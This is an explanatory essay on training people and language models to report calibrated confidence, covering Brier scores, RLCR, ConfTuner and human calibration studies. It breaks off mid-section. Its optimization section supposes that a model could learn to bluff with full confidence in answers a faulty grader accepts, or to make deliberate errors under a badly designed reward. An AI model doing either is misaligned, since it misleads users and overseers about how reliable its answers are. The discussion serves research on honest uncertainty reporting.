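# How training people to judge their own confidence differs from training AI models to report theirs

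## How people and AI models are trained to state accurate confidence

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Psychologists have measured calibration in doctors, executives, bettors and students, and have most often found overconfidence. Since the 1950s they have also tried to improve calibration through training.

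AI researchers have more recently taken up the same problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which often state very high confidence in wrong answers. If a model attached a trustworthy probability to each answer, users could see which ones to check. People who practise stating probabilities and get feedback on the results usually become better calibrated, which seems encouraging for models. Whether practice and feedback will also help a model judge its own work depends largely on what the two kinds of training consist of and what counts as improvement.

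### What a good confidence report looks like

Suppose someone attempts 100 tasks and will succeed at 50 of them. They would be perfectly calibrated if they said "50%" before every task, but those reports would be useless for predicting which tasks will succeed. Now suppose they instead say "90%" before 50 of the tasks and "10%" before the other 50, and succeed at 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. These reports are also perfectly calibrated, and people can use them to decide which tasks to double-check.

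Unlike the constant 50% reports, the 90-and-10 reports show discrimination, meaning that confidence is higher when success is more likely. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated but gives parents no information about whether their own baby is a boy or a girl.

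People who train models usually report calibration and discrimination as separate numbers. They measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group answers with similar stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is 0. They measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Both sets of reports above have an ECE of 0, but the constant 50% reports have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, while the 90-and-10 reports have an AUROC of 0.90.

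The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all tasks, so lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. With the 90-and-10 reports, nine judgments in ten are off by 0.1 and one in ten is off by 0.9, so the score is 0.09.

Reports can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Suppose the person had said "100%" and "60%" instead of "90%" and "10%". The reports would sort the tasks as well as before, so the AUROC would still be 0.90, but the ECE would be 0.30 and the Brier score 0.22. In a standard decomposition that Stone and Opel describe, the Brier score equals the variability of the outcomes (0.25 here, which nobody can control), minus a discrimination term (0.16), plus a miscalibration term (0 for the 90% and 10% reports, 0.13 for the 100% and 60% reports).

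The Brier score is suitable for training as well as measurement because people get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating their true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the squared term, which is smallest when q equals p. A rule that rewards stating the true probability in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, someone with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%.

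### How psychologists train people

Untrained people tend to be overconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the 1983 final report of a research project for the US Office of Naval Research, says that people typically average 80% confidence but get 65% of answers right. When they are completely certain, they are right about 80% of the time. Intensive training with personal feedback helps, but warning people about overconfidence or urging them to be careful makes no difference.

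*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the most intensive early test of such training, in which participants made 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions. They answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two historical events came first. For each question, they chose an answer and wrote down the probability that it was right, from 0.5 for a guess to 1.0 for certainty.

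After each session, participants received a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and an experimenter discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Nobody told them the correct answer to any question. Psychologists call this kind of summary performance feedback because it describes how well a person judges overall, whereas outcome feedback reveals whether each judgment was right.

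The training worked, with almost all the improvement coming right after the first round of feedback and little from the ten further sessions. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives figures for 12 of the trained people. Their average overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0, and the miscalibration term of their Brier score fell from 0.015 to 0.005. That is roughly equivalent to the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrinking from 12 points to 7. A second experiment with only three training sessions produced the same pattern.

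The gains transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Stone and Opel point out in their review of the study that discrimination did not improve. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, so the average gain includes people who had little to learn. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were unsure why the training worked as well as it did.

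Koriat and colleagues suggest that people may improve quickly because they judge how doubtful they feel and then translate the feeling into a number, and the translation is easy to correct. Someone who learns that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can start giving lower numbers. The researchers add that this explanation is incomplete, since a corrected translation should have carried over to questions on other subjects.

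Some of the effect may last. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same two researchers compared 15 of the 24 people they had trained with 12 untrained people, on 500 questions, between three months and a year after the training. The miscalibration term was 0.0055 for the trained group and 0.0118 for the untrained group. However, both groups raised their confidence far too little when the questions got easier, so each group looked best calibrated at one particular level of difficulty. The trained group got 67% right on this test, the same as in the last round of training, and the researchers concede that this group may just have been lucky in the test it got.

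Companies now sell calibration courses that add a good deal to the 1980 training. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested one of these courses on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and contains 200 practice questions, as many as a single session in 1980. It gives both outcome and performance feedback, and it teaches people to assume an answer is wrong and then look for reasons why. The analysts received a certificate but no pay.

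On questions that asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, the analysts started out overconfident and improved. On true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more underconfident. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had become less confident in general, not better at monitoring what they knew. So calibration training works for people on average, on tasks where they start out overconfident, but the claim is weaker the more a case differs from that.

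### How researchers train a model

Models are usually trained to solve problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt is graded, and an algorithm changes the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. For questions with known answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Admitting ignorance gets 0, the same as a confident mistake, so a model that doesn't know the answer does better on average by guessing.

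In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) include the model's stated confidence in the reward calculation, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Training runs as follows for each question.

1. The model receives the question and an instruction to write four things in order: its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The longer version of the instruction asks for specific doubts and permits the model to write that it can find no more.
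2. The model produces 32 attempts. A degree of randomness in the choice of words makes them differ, so both the answers and the confidence figures vary.
3. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. For factual questions it is a program that looks for an exact match with the answer key, and for mathematics a program that checks whether two expressions are equivalent.
4. A formula turns the mark and the confidence into a reward.
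5. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the 32 and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Attempts that did better than average become more likely, and the others less likely.

The formula is R = y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. This is the old reward for being right minus the Brier penalty. The model also gets a reward for keeping to the required format. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.25 at 50%.

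If a model gets a question right in half of its attempts, attempts that state 90% confidence receive an average reward of 0.09, while attempts that state 50% receive 0.25. Over many such questions, training moves the model toward stating 50%. If the model gets the question right nine times out of ten, stating 90% brings a higher reward. Damani and colleagues also prove that, under this formula, a model can never raise its average reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right, which is not true of every scoring rule.

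*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains the same formula in another way, by considering a user who accepts the model's answer only if its stated confidence reaches some threshold p. An accepted answer scores 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. A more cautious user sets a higher p, which increases the penalty for a wrong answer. Adding up this score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2, and doubling that gives the RLCR reward. The training therefore favours confidence figures that serve users at every threshold, weighted equally.

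In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one passage of text. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had good reason to be more confident in some answers than in others. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

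| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed nearly all the miscalibration but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained with the ordinary reward gave a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 almost every time, whatever the question. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and because it was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE was 0.37. The RLCR model used the full range and gave many answers a confidence between 0.4 and 0.8.

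RLCR improved discrimination, but less than it improved calibration. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement could have come from stating a well-chosen constant.

On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the model given ordinary training and about half that of the untrained model. Stated confidence still misses the success rate by 21 points on average, and Damani and colleagues say such errors are often high in absolute terms. Results on a single dataset can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained with the ordinary reward looked well calibrated because it stated 85–100% confidence in every answer.

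The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. When the researchers gave the ordinary model the RLCR instruction, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. This resembles the finding that feedback improves people's calibration much more than urging them to do better.

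RLCR's results vary between models. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.09, against 0.38 for the ordinary reward. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the ECE only to 0.23, against 0.36. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs with an RLCR-style reward on the larger Qwen3-14B, none of which shifted the stated confidence. In the longest run, it stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the results do not refute the method, but they do show that the right reward formula is not enough by itself to make stated confidence accurate.

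*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in training like step 2, a model learns only from the confidence figures that appear in its own attempts, which may be part of the trouble. If the model practically never writes "0.5", it never gets the better reward for writing it, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Even where RLCR works, the model can keep stating high confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that on a set of mathematics problems, RLCR leaves most stated confidence high and almost none very low, so the model remains overconfident overall.

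### Supervised fine-tuning as the other route

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers specify what the output should have been, or how far off it was, and adjust the model's weights directly, so training doesn't depend on a good output appearing by chance. This is difficult for confidence because a single answer is either right or wrong, and nobody knows the correct confidence figure for it. Earlier methods used substitutes for that figure, such as the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions or the agreement among its repeated answers.

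*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its confidence without first estimating its true chance of being right. The model answers a question and begins the phrase that states its confidence. At that point it has a probability for every number from 0 to 100 that it might write next. The method computes the Brier penalty each number would incur, given whether the answer was right, and averages these penalties, weighted by the numbers' probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. Fine-tuning lowers it by shifting probability from "90" toward smaller numbers. A number can gain probability even if the model has never written it. Li and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to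 its true chance of being right.

They also trained three models of similar size on HotpotQA. On that dataset, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.63 to 0.42, which is still very poor. Averaged over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training, Llama's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11. As with RLCR, the result depends heavily on the model. In the experiments with Qwen3-14B, where the RLCR-style reward had not changed the stated confidence, a form of supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031.

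### The two procedures compared

RLCR is the better comparison with human training because in both cases the learner answers, states a confidence and gets a score. A participant in the 1980 study made 2,200 judgments over the full course and got most of the benefit from feedback on the first 200. The model made far more scored attempts, about 640,000 (32 at each of 20,000 questions), and its rewards rose gradually throughout.

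People and models also get different kinds of feedback. The participants saw a summary of their performance and talked about what it meant. In RLCR, the model gets a single number for each attempt, and it learns any general lesson (such as "lower the high figures") only through a very large number of small adjustments.

A model also has more control over what is graded than participants in the 1980 quiz had. They chose between two printed answers and could not state a confidence below 50%, so choosing the wrong answer on purpose could only hurt their scores. A model writes its own answer and can state any confidence down to zero. RLCR also adjusts the same weights for the reasoning, the answer and the confidence, whereas quiz participants could change the confidence they stated without changing how they arrived at their answers.

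| | People, 1980 training | Model, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | 2,200 judgments per person; 11 summaries, each with a discussion | About 640,000 scored attempts; one number for each |
| Motive | The wish to do well on a personal score | The reward, which makes some outputs more likely than others |
| Who controls the outcome | The participant picks one of two printed answers | The model writes the answer as well as the confidence |
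| Who grades | Experimenters with an answer key | A program with an answer key |
| What changes in the learner | Largely the numbers people attach to their doubts | The weights behind reasoning, answer and confidence together |

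## Three views on how far the human precedent carries over

Calibration training usually helps people who start out overconfident, and RLCR trains a model in much the same way. There are roughly three views on how far the human result applies to models. The optimistic view is that models should learn the skill as people do, only better. People who worry about optimization reply that training pushes a model toward whatever scores well, which may not be an honest report of its confidence. A more sceptical view is that a model may have no sense of certainty to report. The views are partly compatible, and some researchers give arguments for more than one.

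### The optimistic view: models are better pupils

The argument starts from the suggestion by Koriat and colleagues that people translate a feeling of doubt into a number, and that feedback corrects the translation. The feeling seems fairly informative, because people are right more often when they say they are more confident. But in typical results the numbers are too high, with people right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%.

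The next premise is that models are in a similar position. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) argue that models have some information about their own reliability but express it badly. For example, if researchers ask a model the same question many times, the agreement among its answers helps predict whether it is right. Yet when Steyvers and colleagues asked two models to state their confidence, most of the figures fell between roughly 85% and 95%. Their fine-tuning is meant to teach the model to translate its internal uncertainty into a number more accurately.

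Proper scoring rules then reward the correction. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) describe confidence as a betting game in which the model should bet heavily only on answers likely to be right. Their basic reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right given the information it has. Calibration trainers also want people's stated confidence to match their chance of being right.

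Finally, models have two advantages over human pupils. They get far more scored practice, and they have no pride to protect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why people misstate their confidence. Speakers overstate it to persuade, and they hedge to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame if they are wrong. A model has no career or reputation, so it should be easier to train than a person to state the number that scores best.

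Much of this has been in the literature for years. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) already set the goal of having models express uncertainty about claims, as people do, rather than about the next word, but with that uncertainty calibrated to their own knowledge rather than copied from human writing. It presents this as part of making models honest. Researchers still build on scoring rules, as in *RL-ARC* (2026), which combines a Brier penalty with a reward for correct answers. However, the claim about pride goes further than Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, since their case rests on the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues likewise argue from the mathematics of scoring rules, not from the success of human training.

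The premise about people is also uncertain. Koriat and colleagues suspect that some overconfidence arises before people pick a number, because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. If so, the feeling of certainty is itself too strong, and putting a different number on it will help only to a limited extent.

Models have a similar problem. Steyvers and colleagues reasoned that if a model has one underlying sense of confidence, training it to put a number on its confidence in a single answer should also help it say which of two questions it is more likely to get right. That training did not reliably improve the comparisons, and training on comparisons did not reliably improve the numbers. Training on both tasks together worked better. Similarly, the Canadian intelligence analysts' improvement on one kind of question was unrelated to their improvement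 on the other. This makes models look more like people, but it also makes calibration look less like a single skill that either can learn once and use everywhere.

### The optimization view: training rewards whatever scores well

Someone taking a calibration course is normally trying to judge their own knowledge, and knows that the score is only feedback on how well they are doing. If the answer key contains a mistake, they can ignore the mark for that question.

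Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded attempts more likely, whether the reward came from good judgment or from a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a grader accepts every answer that sounds expert, and half of those answers are wrong. Under the RLCR formula, the model would get the highest possible reward by writing expert-sounding answers and stating 100% confidence in all of them. Measured against the grader's marks, it would be perfectly calibrated. More practice would make the problem worse by giving the algorithm more chances to reinforce this behaviour.

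The reward rule can be at fault as well as the grader. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's objective is to maximize its reward, and they show that under a poorly designed rule, a model can earn more reward by making deliberate errors. They also show how to design rules that remove this incentive, so they are not pessimistic about training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model answer first, then training only how it states its confidence in that answer. The model therefore cannot learn to fail on purpose, but this training doesn't improve its answers either.

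In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They argue that models go on stating falsehoods partly because developers optimize them to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how the existing, influential tests are scored rather than adding more tests for false statements. An optimist can infer that better scoring should lead to better behaviour. But if bad scoring can teach a model to bluff, the quality of its confidence reports depends on developers getting the scoring right.

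The same argument casts doubt on the claim that models have nothing to gain from overclaiming. Developers often train chatbots to produce the kinds of responses that people rate highly. Ulmer and colleagues point out that although models have no social motives, this training can favour confident answers if people find them more helpful. A model could then sound as confident as a person trying to impress others.

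But people also respond to what a score rewards. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that what looks like overconfidence or underconfidence can be the best strategy under some rewards. It draws on *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024), which works out the best way to report confidence for several goals.

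Suppose someone answers questions with two options and can only call their confidence "high" or "low". They earn a point for high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. Since they always pick the option that seems likelier, they do best to say "high" every time, even when they are nearly guessing. An observer would call them overconfident, but they may know exactly how unsure they are. In an example from Maniscalco and colleagues, low confidence in a wrong answer earns 5.37 points and high confidence in a right answer earns only 1. The person then does best to say "high" only when their chance of being right is above about 84%.

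We can't infer poor self-knowledge from a person's or a model's overconfidence without knowing what was rewarded. The contrast between people who learn from a score and models that exploit it is also too simple, because people exploit scores too when they notice how and care more about the points than about what the points are meant to measure. But a person may decline to exploit a loophole, whereas reinforcement learning has no step that checks whether the reward was deserved.

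### The sceptical view: there may be nothing to report

Calibration training for people relies on the sense they already have of how sure they are. If a model's "80%" doesn't come from such a sense, training might change the number without giving the model any insight into whether its answer is right.

This could happen even if the training looks successful. Suppose a model is right on 85% of geography questions and 60% of chemistry questions, and learns to state "85%" for every geography answer and "60%" for every chemistry answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would discriminate slightly between right and wrong answers across the two subjects. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong chemistry answers. Low calibration error therefore doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence depends on anything about the particular answer.

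For this reason, some researchers check whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty as well as its accuracy. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), calls a match with internal uncertainty faithful calibration. A model can have either match without the other. If its internal signals are misleadingly strong, it might report them faithfully and still be overconfident. In the geography example, the model's stated confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't report an internal signal.

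The numbers could come from the text that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several collections of writing and found that "100%" is especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotes expressing absolute certainty. They also gave six commercial models the same trivia questions in different imagined settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models' calibration changed drastically from one setting to another. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that training data and context probably influence the uncertainty that models report, but they don't rule out that internal uncertainty also has an influence.

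*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) makes the stronger claim, at least for models without preference training. It compares how often small models in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese use expressions such as "perhaps" or "I don't know". None used them significantly more for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones, and the paper attributes their frequency entirely to the conventions of the training text. This is decent evidence that learning to predict text doesn't automatically teach a model to express doubt when it should. But the English model was GPT-2, which is tiny and very old by current standards, and these results are little evidence of what a capable model could learn if it were trained to report its confidence.

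The most sceptical view is that language models cannot monitor and regulate their own thinking, an ability called metacognition, and only imitate how people talk about doing so. Liu and colleagues describe this as an open debate. They judge that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, but say that a system could have it in a functional sense without being conscious. Only the functional sense matters for confidence training, because users don't need the model to feel doubt. They need its reported confidence to depend on something in the model that predicts whether the answer is right.

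### How human and model metacognition compare

Steyvers and Peters find support for both the optimists and the sceptics. On the same tasks, people and models tend to be overconfident, and their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. People and models can both improve with training. Some models also predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's, which some researchers interpret as a kind of privileged access to themselves.

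People and models may share a basis for confidence. According to one theory, people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in a similar way, by asking it the same question repeatedly and seeing how often it gives the same answer. The analogy is incomplete, though, because the researchers count the answers, not the model. When a model answers once and adds "90% confident", the number may not reflect how often it would give that answer again. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth try to address this by fine-tuning a model to state, after answering once, a confidence based on the agreement among its repeated answers.

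Steyvers and Peters list differences between people and models that give the sceptics more support. Psychologists typically think that human confidence rests on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the thinking that led to the answer. Models may not form one unless their design includes it or someone prompts them to evaluate themselves. RLCR prompts the model to analyse its doubts before it states a confidence, but the written analysis could imitate how people express doubt. Models are also worse than people at distinguishing their own beliefs from those of a speaker they are interpreting. If the same confusion affects their confidence, the confidence a model states might partly reflect how sure someone else would be.

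A model's output probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. The sceptics are therefore right to distrust what untrained models say about themselves, but these models do seem to have useful information that training could teach them to express.

It is less clear whether models can improve their metacognition more than people can. A survey by Liu and colleagues, including Steyvers, cites Steyvers and Peters for the idea that people and models differ in how much feedback and training can improve metacognition. But Steyvers and Peters list trainability as a similarity. Their paper shows that both can improve, without comparing the size of the gains.

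### Five questions that divide the views

1. Does more feedback teach more than a corrected scale? Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training. If models are the better pupils, their extra practice should also help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

2. Does lacking an ego remove the motive to overclaim? Optimists expect models to be more candid than people because they have no reputation to defend. People who worry about optimization expect training on human preferences to reward overclaiming anyway.

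3. Can a scoring rule reward failing on purpose? Everyone can agree that a bad rule might. The disagreement is about whether a well-chosen rule solves the problem in practice or only on paper.

4. What does a model learn when the grader or the measure is faulty? A person may see that a mark is wrong and disregard it. The optimization view predicts that a model will learn the grader's mistakes along with everything else, and will become confident in whatever the grader accepts.

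5. Does stated confidence reflect a model's internal uncertainty, and can training tie the two together? Optimists expect training to teach the model to express a signal it already has. Sceptics expect that it may instead teach the model which numbers usually score well on which kinds of question.

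## Whether more feedback teaches more than a corrected scale

Optimists expect models to learn calibration better than people do, partly because models get far more practice. Practice can correct the scale, so that answers previously given "90%" get "75%", but even a lot of practice doesn't automatically improve discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

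### How much feedback people and models get

Only feedback that scores the stated confidence is relevant here, which excludes the ordinary right-or-wrong reward that developers use to grade many answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with this reward, the AUROC of its stated confidence on mathematics problems was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

The model in the main RLCR experiment made roughly 290 times as many scored attempts as each participant in the 1980 training. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model attempted only 20,000 different questions. If it gives the same answer to a question 32 times, only the first mark adds information about how often it is right.

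The model was also getting better at the task, so confidence that was accurate early in training was too low later, and some of the feedback served to raise it to match the model's new accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may be one reason RLCR's calibration carries over to new tasks better than other methods' does. The people in the 1980 study never learned the correct answers, so their knowledge probably stayed about the same.

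### What a larger sample can correct

Suppose someone makes 200 judgments, spread evenly over six confidence levels from 50% to 100%, so that about 33 are at the 80% level. If the person's true success rate at that level is 80%, chance will typically move the observed rate by about 7 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/33) ≈ 0.07).

| Scored judgments | Judgments at the 80% level | Typical chance error |
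|---|---|---|
| 200 (one session in 1980) | 33 | 7 points |
| 2,200 (the full 1980 course) | 367 | 2 points |
| 20,000 (one per RLCR question) | 3,333 | 0.7 points |

A hundred times as much feedback makes the estimate of someone's overall success rate ten times as precise. But 200 judgments are enough to detect ordinary overconfidence, because they give that rate to within about 3 percentage points, and untrained people's confidence is typically off by 15. This may partly explain why the first round of feedback in the 1980 study produced almost all of the improvement.

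Even a precise correction can leave discrimination unchanged, because lowering every "90%" to "75%" and every "70%" to "60%" keeps the answers in the same order. To improve discrimination, people usually have to give different numbers to answers they would previously have rated the same. That requires information about the individual answers, which a graph of average performance doesn't contain.

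### What feedback teaches people

Stone and Opel tested this with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. They then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups before judging another 100 slides. One group received graphs of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another attended a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the periods, and a control group did an unrelated task.

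| Hard slides, before → after | Overconfidence | Discrimination term of the Brier score (higher is better) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Control group | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. The students who got it mostly stopped using 0% and 100% and gave numbers between 30% and 70%. The lecture improved discrimination but didn't change overconfidence on the hard slides. On the easy slides, it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the students reasonably assumed they had learned a lot but couldn't tell how much.

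The other results for the easy slides are less clear, because the control group's discrimination also improved and overconfidence did not change significantly more with calibration feedback than it did in the control group.

I would be wrong to read the lecture's effect as better self-knowledge.

The students were judging the artworks rather than their own answers. Suppose someone says "75%" or "25%" for every slide and is right three times out of four. They discriminate between the periods, but they are always 75% confident in their answer, so we can't use their confidence to tell which answers are wrong. The lecture raised the share of correct answers on the hard slides by 14 points, so the gain in discrimination may simply reflect better knowledge of art.

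Two earlier studies that Stone and Opel review are more relevant because they measured discrimination, meaning whether people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. One is the 1980 training. In the other, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people predict football results. Feedback about calibration improved calibration but not discrimination. Another group received feedback about discrimination and didn't improve on any measure. Stone and Opel found one exception, a 1988 study in which feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. They suspect this was an artefact, since people may have used more confidence levels after the feedback, which can raise the discrimination score by itself.

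Feedback doesn't always correct the scale either. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another also received a score for each judgment, based on a modified logarithmic rule, and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block of questions.

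A score after every judgment is closer to the feedback a model gets in RLCR than the graphs and conversations of 1980 were. Experienced facilitators may not be essential, though Martin and Mandel note that the successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with them. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found that less than 30 minutes of training in an app modestly reduced overconfidence among business students forecasting American football. The tournament had 153 students, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept, so it does little to offset the two larger experiments.

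The best evidence on long practice comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government's intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. They answered questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election, and saw their Brier scores change as the questions closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to an hour of online training in probability, which included a warning about overconfidence and a practice test with feedback.

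Among people working alone, overconfidence averaged 4.3 points without the training and 2.0 points with it. The benefit showed no sign of fading during the forecasting year. Trained forecasters were slightly less confident and slightly more accurate, so the training did a little more than lower their stated confidence. Working in teams also helped, and trained teams were overconfident by only 0.7 points.

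Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, but they had too little feedback for this to show that people stop learning from it. The average forecaster answered only 65 questions, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 6 points, so they could not have reliably detected an overconfidence of 4 points in their own results. A model's much larger supply of feedback is an advantage for corrections this small.

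In the same study, forecasts made with 100% confidence came true less often (84% of the time) than those made with 95% confidence (90%). In such a case, correcting the numbers can improve discrimination a little, because it changes their order.

### What confidence training teaches models

RLCR's rise in AUROC on HotpotQA, to 0.69, is hard to explain as a corrected scale. But the model may not have needed to learn a new way to spot its mistakes. Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability that the model trained with the ordinary reward gave to the words of its answer. That probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, although nobody had trained the model to report its confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the confidence that the RLCR model stated, so RLCR seems to have added something there.

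Repeated attempts at the same question may matter more than the total number of attempts. The reward favours confidence that matches the model's success rate across its attempts at a question, so the model gets feedback about how reliable it is on that question. A person answers each question once and can't easily forget it and try again 31 times.

Steyvers and colleagues used repeated answers more directly, in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. For each training question, they did the following.

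1. They asked the model the question ten times and recorded its most common answer.
2. They calculated the share of the ten answers that agreed with it, which they call the consistency score.
3. They looked up how often the model was right on all the questions in the dataset with that score. On a set of college-level questions, for example, a score of 8 out of 10 might go with a success rate of only 35%.
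4. They trained the model to give its most common answer with that success rate as its confidence, after adding a random amount of up to 5 points in either direction. The random amount led the model to use a wider range of numbers but made no measurable difference to calibration or discrimination.

The training sets contained 2,000 college-level questions, 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems and 800 trivia questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the three familiar subjects, and used a model trained on all the familiar subjects for the three new ones.

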